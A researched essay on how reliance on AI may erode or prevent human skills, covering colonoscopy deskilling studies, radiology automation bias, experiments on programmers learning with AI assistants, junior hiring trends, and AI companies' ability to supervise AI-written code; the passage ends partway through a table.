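In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that installed detection software in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. From then on, the equipment switched the AI on for some days and off for others. The doctors therefore still did some examinations unaided, which the researchers could compare with examinations from about three months before the software arrived. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after installation, to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

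The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The team also compared odds, meaning the number of examinations that found an adenoma divided by the number that did not. After adjusting for the patients' age, sex and symptoms and for differences between doctors, they calculated an odds ratio of 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89), where 1 would mean no change.

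The rate fell at all four centres, and it fell most at the centre with the highest starting rate, by 12.1 percentage points from 39.7%. Only four doctors improved. The five women's combined rate fell by 15.1 points and the fourteen men's by 2.9, but Budzyń and colleagues advise caution about such comparisons because some doctors did so few examinations.

They suspect that doctors who get used to prompts become less motivated and less focused when they have to look for themselves. They support this with a laboratory study by Troya and colleagues, in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the picture when the AI was on. Healthcare in Europe (2025) quoted a commentary that called the Polish result the "first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling".

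### Objections and replies

In a before-and-after study, anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the result. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, between two and six weeks after the four centres installed the software. This freed capacity, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with the AI on.

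The later patients were somewhat younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and 45% were men, up from 38%. Their lower age should reduce the detection rate, and the larger share of men should raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, thinks some differences between the patients probably remained after the adjustment. She also notes that the overall rate of 25.7% was low compared with the US target of 35%.

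The study has no data on withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back. Doctors who hurry this inspection find less, and those in the study might have hurried for either of two reasons. They might have had more patients to see, in which case the AI would not be the cause, or they might have come to rely on the AI.

The results with the AI on also give some reason to doubt that the doctors lost skill. On those days they found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients, or 25.3%. An earlier trial of the same software had found a relative gain of about 20%, which would have raised the original rate of 28.4% to about 34%. Detection was lower than expected both with and without the AI, which could be because the patients of early 2022 had fewer adenomas or because the doctors looked less carefully whether the AI was on or off.

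Budzyń and colleagues interpret these figures differently, suggesting that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in the unaided group may already have become less attentive through using it. Zhou replies that one would have to check, in each trial, whether those doctors had used AI before.

Margondai and colleagues object that other measures did not clearly fall, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy went from 0.54 to 0.43, a difference that could be due to chance. Advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. Doctors found cancer in six patients before AI was introduced and in eight afterwards.

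This objection is weaker than it looks, because a drop from 0.54 to 0.43 is a fall of about a fifth, the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate. The drop was not statistically significant because the number of adenomas varies widely from patient to patient. There were only about 50 advanced adenomas before and 40 after, so the study could easily have missed a fall of a fifth in those too. Still, the doctors may have overlooked mainly small adenomas that posed little danger.

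Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility of regression to the mean, the tendency for a more ordinary result to follow an unusually good one. This could explain why rates fell furthest at the centres where they started highest. But it could explain the fall at all four centres only if every one had happened to do unusually well in autumn 2021.

The journal printed letters about the study in December 2025. In one with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the result but suggest that doctors may have shifted their effort to other parts of the examination. When software alerts them to polyps, doctors might focus less on scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole lining or judging what the polyps are. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this shift harmless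 provided that the clinic preserves the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish data cannot show whether the doctors became better at anything else.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that they had meant to generate a hypothesis, not to prove one, and that trials are now needed to establish whether the effect is real. In the original paper they had defended their short time frame by arguing that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for other reasons. If so, the doctors are also unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in that time. If the AI did cause the fall, a lapse in attention is a more plausible explanation, and attention might recover soon after the AI is removed.

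### The Norwegian trial

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. Seven were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000.

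The team counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, instead of using the adenoma detection rate. Norway's national register collects the polyp count, which needs no laboratory result. The team expected AI to raise this figure in both groups and the improvement to last after they took the AI away.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
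| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was on (adjusted odds ratio 1.43, interval 1.11 to 1.84), but returned to about their starting level after it was removed (1.03, 0.79 to 1.34). The 36.3% in the table looks like a lasting gain because the patients in the last phase were older and fewer of them had inflammatory bowel disease, a condition in which these doctors found few polyps.

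For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio after the AI's removal was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12), adjusted for differences between doctors but not between patients. Three of the six found more than before, and the other three found less. The AI had also made no significant difference to their results while it was in use.

The trial had no group of doctors who never used AI, so it could not separate the effect of the software from the effect of time. On average, the inexperienced doctors' last phase came 17 months after their first, and ordinary learning over that period could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

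Another difficulty is that some of the experienced doctors may have been averse to the software, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest. They also report that some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing. Doctors who largely ignored the software would have had little opportunity to become dependent on it.

### Can both results be right?

The Norwegian interval for experienced doctors excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69, so the trial is evidence against a lasting loss of that size. But the two intervals overlap from 0.76 to 0.89, and a true odds ratio in that range would be compatible with both. Dividing the Polish ratio by the Norwegian one gives 0.74, with a rough interval, calculated from the published ones, of 0.54 to 1.03. Chance could therefore account for the whole difference between the studies. The Norwegian result is also compatible with a sizeable loss, because an odds ratio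 of 0.76 would lower a detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%.

The teams also measured different things. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 mm, so unlike the Polish one, it would not show a decline if doctors who are used to AI mainly overlook tiny adenomas. The Norwegian team included patients with inflammatory bowel disease, whom the Polish team left out, and used a different manufacturer's software.

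The timing may matter most. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, and the experienced ones did their final examinations an average of about four months after their examinations with AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is removed. This would reconcile the studies and fits the idea of a lapse in attention, but neither team measured the same doctors' unaided work both during and after a period of AI use.

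The Norwegian trial is reassuring for a clinic that plans to stop using AI permanently, but less so for one whose software suddenly fails, because its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish ones, with no time to readjust. On present evidence, a temporary fall in vigilance is more likely than a lasting loss of skill, though the fall in Poland may have had nothing to do with AI.

### Longer use and doctors who train with AI

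Three months is a short time to lose a skill, so studies of longer use are valuable. Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on their study, reports no decline in doctors' performance when they worked without AI. Doctors who began with a detection rate of 25% or more improved, while those who began lower showed no significant change. The research team included developers of the software. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that over three years doctors may improve for other reasons.

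*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, points out that doctors working without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. It suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. Okumura and colleagues did not allocate patients at random, so other differences between the patients could be responsible. But if AI mostly adds tiny adenomas to the count, a higher detection rate no longer means that a doctor is better at preventing cancer.

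In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found no sign that learning with AI prevents doctors from developing the skill. They compared three endoscopists who had trained with the software used in the Polish study and three who had trained without it. Each then did 1,000 colonoscopies without AI. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, against 30.3% for the others. They also found sessile lesions, flat growths that are easy to overlook, in 12.5% of patients, against 7.1%.

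Orzeszko and colleagues think that frequent alerts taught the trainees to inspect the bowel thoroughly. The software marks a spot and leaves the trainee to judge it, whereas a coding assistant can do a programmer's whole exercise. But each group had only three trainees, who were not randomly assigned, so the study's 6,000 patients make the difference look more certain than it is. Orzeszko and colleagues cite detection rates ranging from 14% to 36% among trainees, so a gap of five points could reflect who was in which group.

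### Other branches of medicine

Evidence from other specialties is scarce. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched four databases for studies of AI and doctors' diagnostic performance, including their unaided performance after using AI. The review includes only one study of that unaided performance, the Polish one. The search, last updated in August 2026, missed the Norwegian trial, so it may have missed others. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* only surveys how lung specialists perceive the risk. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

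Experiments in breast screening have measured how well radiologists perform when the AI they are using makes a mistake. In one that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. In another, ten readers looked at cancers that an AI system had missed. They caught 71% working alone but only 39% with the AI.

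Both experiments used far more errors than a real system would make, and they demonstrate automation bias and complacency rather than loss of skill. But they show why a clinic that never turns its AI off should still care how well its doctors can spot abnormalities themselves. Spadaccini and colleagues warn that detection software probably misses flat and serrated growths more often because its training data contained too few of them. Doctors then have to find what the software missed, so the clinic's ability to check its AI depends on their skill.

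### How a clinic could detect erosion in its own staff

A clinic needs to record its doctors' unaided results before it installs the AI, because it cannot collect them afterwards. It then needs regular days with the AI off, scheduled in advance, because doctors who choose when to switch it off may do so for the easiest patients. A group of clinics could also introduce the software at different times and use those still waiting to see what happens to detection rates without it.

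For every examination, staff should record who did it, whether the AI was on, how long the withdrawal took and how clean the bowel was. They should also record the patient's age, sex and reason for referral, and the number, size and type of growths that the pathologist confirmed. The Polish study lacked withdrawal times and many of the reasons for referral, which is why much of the argument about it cannot be settled.

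Van de Sande and colleagues want clinics to report performance with and without AI separately, and an invented example shows why. Before a clinic buys AI, its doctors find adenomas in 30% of patients. A year later, they use AI for 80% of patients and find adenomas in 36% of those, but in only 24% of the rest. The combined rate is 33.6%, so the clinic appears to have improved even though its doctors' unaided detection rate has fallen by a fifth.

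The harder problem is numbers. Pedersen and colleagues planned their trial to detect a rise from 30% to 35%. They wanted an 80% chance of finding a difference that size if it existed, at the usual 5% threshold for significance. They settled on 688 colonoscopies per phase in each experience group, or 1,376 per phase in all. A standard approximation for the number needed in each period is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

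where p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates before and after. For 30% and 35% it gives 1,374, almost exactly the Norwegian total for both groups together. With only 688 in each period, the chance of detecting the change would be about 51%. The same formula shows what a clinic would need to detect a fall from 30%:

| Unaided rate falls from 30% to | Unaided colonoscopies needed in each period |
|---|---|
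| 20% | about 290 |
| 24% | about 860 |
| 25% | about 1,250 |
| 27% | about 3,550 |

A clinic that does 2,500 colonoscopies a year and switches the AI off one day in five would collect 500 unaided examinations a year, so it would need two and a half years to detect a fall of five percentage points. For a single doctor with 100 unaided examinations in each period, the rate would have to drop from 30% to about 14% for the clinic to have an 80% chance of detecting it. These figures assume that the patients stay the same, so a real clinic would probably need more examinations.

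A running total can give earlier warning. Okumura and colleagues used a version called cumulative-sum analysis. If the expected rate is 30%, the clinic adds 0.7 for each patient in whom the doctor finds an adenoma and subtracts 0.3 for each of the others. As long as the doctor keeps to 30%, the total has no tendency to rise or fall. If the true rate drops to 24%, the total falls by about 6 for every 100 patients. Chance alone commonly moves it by 4 or 5 over 100 patients, so the clinic would still need several hundred patients to be confident that the rate had dropped.

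Days with the AI off could also serve as practice, which van de Sande and colleagues recommend, but nobody has shown that they preserve skill. Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian study, told Lenharo that there is no established solution yet. Some patients may also miss a diagnosis when the AI is off. The number is uncertain because AI raised detection in randomised trials but showed no benefit in many studies of everyday practice.

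A study by Sinonquel and colleagues, described by Spadaccini and colleagues, suggests a way to avoid that drawback. The endoscopist worked without seeing the AI's prompts while a second person watched them on another screen. The second observer raised the detection rate by only 1.1 percentage points, mostly through small adenomas. A clinic that repeated this every few months could count the growths its doctors missed and still remove them during the same examination. It would have to pay for the second observer, and doctors who know that someone is watching may look more carefully than usual.

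## Software developers who learn with AI: skills that never form

The endoscopists in the Polish study had an average of almost 28 years' experience before they used AI. A programmer who starts work today may have an AI assistant from the first day, and so risks never developing skills rather than losing them. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested for this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* by having 52 programmers learn something new, half with AI and half without.

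Anthropic, an AI company that sells coding assistants, published the experiment in January 2026. Tamkin works there, and Shen did the research on one of its fellowships. The result was unwelcome for the company, which is some reason to trust it.

### An hour with an unfamiliar library

Trio is a library of ready-made code for the programming language Python. Programmers use it to write asynchronous programs, which do other work while they wait for something slow, such as a reply from a server. None of the participants had used Trio, though all had more than a year's experience of Python and wrote it at least once a week.

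The participants had 35 minutes to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, then a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Everyone had instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and would write the whole solution on request. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions covered finding faults in code, reading code and the concepts behind Trio.

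Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping the group without AI from using it. In the first pilot study, 35% of that group used AI anyway, and about a quarter did so in the second, despite explicit warnings. The researchers then recruited through a different platform and checked screen recordings.

In the main study, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, so it may have been slightly smaller than those averages suggest. The gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738). If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance in about one in a hundred such experiments (p = 0.01). The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find out why code fails, and narrowest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned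 this breakdown, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391). But four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, and nobody with AI did. AI had saved significant time in an earlier pilot, but several people without it got stuck on ordinary Python syntax there, and the researchers added syntax hints for the main study. The speed result therefore applies to a short exercise with good instructions, and Anthropic expects larger savings on repetitive or familiar work.

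Most participants were experienced programmers learning a new tool, although the company describes them as "mostly junior". More than half had been coding for seven years or longer, and only four for three years or less. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, but with only four near-beginners, the experiment provides little evidence about people who are still learning to program. Six people in the group without AI had full marks on a preliminary check of asynchronous concepts, compared with three in the AI group. This slight difference at the start could account for a small part of the gap in scores.

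### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns.

| What the person did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking the AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
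| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Half of these people did about as well on the quiz as those without AI, or better. The seven who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who had the AI write everything. The two who generated code and then asked about it otherwise worked in almost the same way as the people who delegated the whole task, and a manager looking at the finished programs could not have told the two groups apart. People who typed out the AI's code by hand learned about as much as those who pasted it.

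However, the participants chose their own ways of working. Those who asked good questions may have already known more or been more curious. An average for two people also means very little. Anthropic accepts that the analysis does not show that any pattern caused better learning.

### Making and repairing mistakes

The median participant ran into three errors without AI and one with it. Twelve people finished both tasks without any error, and ten of them had AI. Shen and Tamkin think the AI group learned less because it ran into fewer errors.

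Some of the errors were typing slips, but fixing others taught people how Trio works. In Python, calling an asynchronous function only prepares it to run, and the programmer has to add "await" to run it and get the result. Forgetting "await" produces a warning that the function was never awaited. Another error appears when a programmer calls a function before giving it to Trio, which needs the function itself so that it can decide when to run it. To fix either error, the programmer has to find out when functions run, which was one of the things the quiz tested. If the assistant puts "await" in the right place, the program works and the programmer has no reason to ask why "await" is needed.

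Running into errors does not seem to be enough for people to learn. The seven people who asked the AI only about concepts fixed their many errors themselves and scored 65%. The four who took their errors to the AI scored 24%, the lowest of any group, even though they spent the most time on the task. This fits Bainbridge's view that people come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the result. But the researchers did not vary the number of errors people met, so this explanation is still a hypothesis. People without AI also spent more time writing code, which might have helped them in other ways.

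Debugging matters to employers because programmers use the same skill to find faults in AI-written code. If junior staff don't learn it, their firm becomes less able to check code just as the amount of AI-written code is growing.

### From one hour to a career

Participants had little reason to learn Trio well. They received a flat $150, were told to work as fast as they could, and would probably never use the library again. A developer who has to maintain a Trio program for a year will eventually meet its errors and may catch up. But if the assistant deals with those errors too, the developer may keep missing the same lesson. Heavy use is common among young developers. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reviews a study by Hibi in which developers aged 16 to 25 reported that AI supported 70–80% of their programming.

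Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people who simply hand a task to AI learn less from it, but disputes what this implies. He points out that half the study's AI users spent much of their time retyping the assistant's code, and calculates that the rest were 25% faster than people without AI. He is also puzzled that the study used GPT-4o, which was already an old model. Finally, he argues that employers pay engineers to deliver working software, so someone who avoids a much faster tool is worse at the job even if they learn more.

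Goedecke argues that developers who learn less from each task with AI could make up for it by completing more tasks. A developer who learns 75% as much per task but completes a third more tasks would learn just as much in total, and over a wider range of code. He does not know whether this happens in practice.

A rough calculation from the experiment suggests that doing more tasks might make up for a slight loss of learning per task, but probably not for the loss that comes with full delegation. The people who delegated everything took 19.5 minutes, compared with about 25 for people without AI, so they could do 28% more tasks in the same time. Their quiz score was 58% of the other group's. Multiplying 1.28 by 0.58 gives about 0.75, so they would still learn about a quarter less overall. The same calculation for the seven people who asked only about concepts gives 1.1, a small gain. These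 estimates treat a quiz score as a measure of what someone learned that day, which is crude, and only four people delegated everything.

The risk is greater with newer tools because they write more of the code. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Half had an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent worked faster and more accurately, but did much worse on questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations.

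All the students then had to add features to their game with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, because they started from better code. After adjusting for that head start, Balepur and colleagues found that the agent group did worse. In that group, students with little background in web development produced first versions as accurate as those of the most knowledgeable students, but understood them less well. An employer who judges juniors by finished work would miss this difference. However, the questions tested whether students understood the single program they were working on, not whether they had learned a skill they could use elsewhere.

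### Larger and longer studies

The largest of these experiments used fraction problems or reading questions rather than programming. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people recruited online. Some participants had an assistant built on GPT-5 that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip a problem without penalty, and the researchers used skipping as a measure of giving up.

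| Trial | Solved with no AI earlier | Solved after AI | Skipped with no AI earlier | Skipped after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, improved design | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The original fractions trial probably exaggerated the effect. It excluded people who could not solve at least three practice problems, but weak participants could pass this test by copying the AI's answers, so more of them stayed in the AI group. In the improved trial, Liu and colleagues tested everyone before giving them AI. The gap in problems solved shrank to six points but remained statistically significant, while the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

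In that trial, 61% of the AI users said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. The hint group did about as well as people who had never had AI. This matches the patterns among the Trio learners, and in both cases people chose how to use the assistant.

Liu and colleagues suggest that once people have seen a problem solved in seconds, solving one alone feels like more effort. If so, a junior developer might become less willing to struggle with an error as well as less able to fix it. But the sessions lasted about 15 minutes, the final problems came immediately afterwards, and pay did not depend on the answers. Some people may simply have been annoyed to lose the assistant. The trials are good evidence of a short-term effect, but they cannot show whether it lasts until the next day.

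*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) covers a longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it in their practice: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries after a failure. After the release of ChatGPT, ordinary users who showed these signs one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points, a difference equal to roughly 6% of the average gain.

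Yao found no significant slowdown among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Those who started in the AI era and shifted furthest towards the AI-like pattern even tended to be in teams that did better at one of these contests, though the association was borderline (p = 0.055). He suggests that the qualifying rounds select people who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it as a substitute. The study's main weakness is that good programmers also solve problems at the first attempt, so the signs of AI use may partly reflect ability. The ordinary users' ratings are also a poor measure of unaided performance, because they come from contests where nobody stops them using AI. Even so, a loss of 6% over several years is far smaller than you would expect from the quiz gap after one hour.

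Most long studies of working developers have not measured how well they would program without AI. Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, instead analysed two years of activity logs from 800 developers and found that AI users write more code and also delete more. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) reports a modest shift towards verification among professional engineers who were asked over time how their work had changed.

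### Where senior developers come from

A firm may not notice if its juniors learn less, because experienced colleagues can review their work. But those colleagues started as juniors too, and the firm will need to replace them.

In an invented example, a firm has 100 senior developers. Each year 8% of them leave and the firm promotes eight juniors, so the number stays at 100. It takes five years for a junior to become a senior. The firm then halves its intake of juniors, or keeps the intake the same but only half of them learn enough to be promoted. For five years nothing happens, because the people it promotes joined before the change. After that it can promote only four a year:

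next year's seniors = 0.92 × this year's seniors + 4

| Years after promotions halve | Senior developers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 5 | 83 |
| 10 | 72 |
| 20 | 59 |
| In the long run | 50 |

The number settles at 50 because 8% of 50 is four, so as many people leave as arrive. The firm will find it hard to reverse the decline quickly. If its managers restore training to its old level when the number falls to 72, the first extra promotions still come five years later, when the number is down to 64. Ten years after that, it is about 84.

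A firm that promotes people by length of service would still have 100 senior developers after ten years, but 28 of them would lack the skill expected at that level. The firm could hire from competitors, but if most firms have made the same change, this only moves the shortage from one firm to another.

The fall from 100 senior developers to 50 does no harm if AI improves enough for 50 to do the work of 100. That is possible, and a firm that expects it may be sensible to train fewer people. But the firm would be relying on a forecast of how good AI will be in 15 years. If the forecast is wrong, the firm can't quickly produce developers with ten years' experience.

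### Are firms hiring fewer juniors?

Employment among young people has weakened in the jobs where AI can do the most. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month up to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, an estimate of how far language models could take over or speed up their tasks. Software development is one of the exposed occupations.

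Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of 22–25-year-olds employed in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three fifths rose by about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a shortfall of 15% a year earlier. This was mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

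If the firm in the example permanently cut its intake by 19%, it would have about 89 seniors ten years after promotions began to fall, and eventually 81. This decline is slower than in the halving case, but still serious.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Occupations more and less exposed to AI were already on somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. When the researchers compared only the most and least exposed fifths, the gap for young workers was 18 percentage points. It fell to nine points when they adjusted for the share of workers in each occupation with a degree, and to eight, no longer statistically significant, when they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work. The adjustment for degrees is hard to interpret. Something else may have hurt the market for graduates, or AI may affect graduate jobs most because it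 is good at what people learn from textbooks.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, blame remote work for weak junior hiring. The Irish Times' *What if remote working, not AI, is to blame for weak junior* (2026) explains that new staff need more supervision and learn by working alongside senior colleagues, which is harder from home, so employers hire fewer of them. The jobs most exposed to AI are often also the easiest to do remotely, so the two causes are difficult to separate.

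Lambert and Schindler used data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they analysed AI and remote work separately, a large difference in exposure to either was associated with a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. The timing also supports their finding. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT.

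Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation using Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, and the gap only narrowed from 18 points to 15. They add that the decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, which would not be expected if remote work were the cause, and that it kept growing until mid-2026. One team measured the number of young people in work and the other measured the junior share of new hires, so both sets of figures may be right. Together they are good evidence that fewer people are starting in these jobs, but not that AI is the main reason.

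The cause matters more for choosing a remedy than for a firm's future supply of seniors. If remote work is to blame, the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining* suggests that employers redesign hybrid work around training and mentoring. That would also help juniors who rely on AI, because someone would be there to ask them why their code works.

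### Training juniors with AI

The most relevant trial inside firms involved patent lawyers. Autor and colleagues gave some of them an AI tool for three months and compared them with a control group. The trial included 133 lawyers at 11 American firms, according to The Signal, a newsletter on AI. Lawyers wrote better drafts with the tool, and juniors improved the most. On a later task without AI, lawyers who had used the tool still scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on average than the control group, but Yao reports that only the senior lawyers outperformed it.

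The juniors' average was no better or worse than that of juniors who had never had the tool, which counts against the idea that AI generally stops people from learning. But more of them did well and more did badly. The researchers interpret this to mean that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

Yao also describes a call centre where an AI assistant suggested replies to staff. During outages, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before it was introduced. They may have learned from the suggestions, though they had also been in the job longer by then.

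The way an AI assistant helps seems to affect how much people learn. In a trial in high school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues, which Yao summarises, pupils with ordinary ChatGPT got 48% better grades in practice but 17% worse grades in an exam without AI. A version that gave hints improved practice grades without lowering exam grades. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a similar test that the makers of a learning tool ran with 54 people learning to code. One group had an unrestricted assistant, and another had an AI teacher that would not give complete solutions. A third group, which had the same restriction and a workbench for running and debugging their own code, improved the most. This fits Shen and Tamkin's view that people learn by repairing their own errors, but each group had fewer than 20 people and the makers were testing their own product.

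A firm can adopt some of this easily, since Claude Code and ChatGPT already have learning modes that explain more. But a junior developer with a deadline can turn the mode off, and the people who most need it may be the most likely to do so. Goedecke suggests that engineers may one day have to spend 20% of their time studying their own code, as doctors set time aside for courses. This would protect learning from deadlines but use up much of the time that AI saves.

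Whatever method a firm chooses, it also needs to measure how its juniors perform without AI. Yao recommends assessments without AI, like the contests in his study. Twice a year, a firm could give each junior an unfamiliar program that contains a fault and ask them to find it unaided. The firm would then see which juniors are learning, several years before it has to decide whether to promote them.

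## AI companies that build AI with AI: can they still check the work?

Anthropic and OpenAI sell AI systems to programmers and use the same systems to build their next ones. They have handed more of their own expert work to AI than almost any other organisation. According to Fortune (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said in January that Claude, its AI model, wrote 70–90% of the company's code. Microsoft said in April 2025 that its own figure was about 30%. Both AI companies can hire programmers who learned to program before AI, but even experts cannot read everything that thousands of AI agents produce.

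### Anthropic's staff in August 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 transcripts of work with Claude Code, its coding agent (Anthropic 2025, *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*). Staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. But more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work to it.

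They mostly handed over tasks that were easy to check, low-stakes or boring, and kept design decisions and anything that required knowledge of the organisation. Many said this boundary kept shifting, and the transcripts support this. Between February and August 2025, the share of sessions that involved planning or designing code rose from 1% to 10%. On average, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from about 10 to 21, while the number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

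One engineer compared this to learning to trust Google Maps, which he at first used only on unfamiliar routes but came to follow even on his daily commute.

Some staff worried that they were losing skills, or the understanding of a system that comes from debugging it by hand. Staff also asked each other for help less often. One employee took 80–90% of their questions to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came to him less often, though he thought they got better answers and learned faster.

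Anthropic calls the central difficulty the "paradox of supervision" because people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by relying on it. Bainbridge made the same argument about plant operators, and now staff at the company that builds the automation are making it. One employee worried less about being able to do the work alone than about being able to use AI safely. Some engineers solved problems without Claude to stay sharp. Another admitted that his skills were fading but thought they would come back if he needed them.

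The survey recorded what staff believed, but nobody tested what they could do without Claude. The company that makes Claude ran the survey, the answers were not anonymous, and people with strong opinions were probably more likely to reply. Shen and Tamkin's later experiment tested unaided performance, but on programmers from outside the company.

### What the companies measured in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have since published figures on how much of their work AI does. Anthropic gave one in *When AI builds itself* and another in its R&D Automation Index of September 2026, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher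 a few days. Help Net Security reported how often people had to step in.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude | Lines merged into Anthropic's production code that the company can attribute to Claude | Over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025 |
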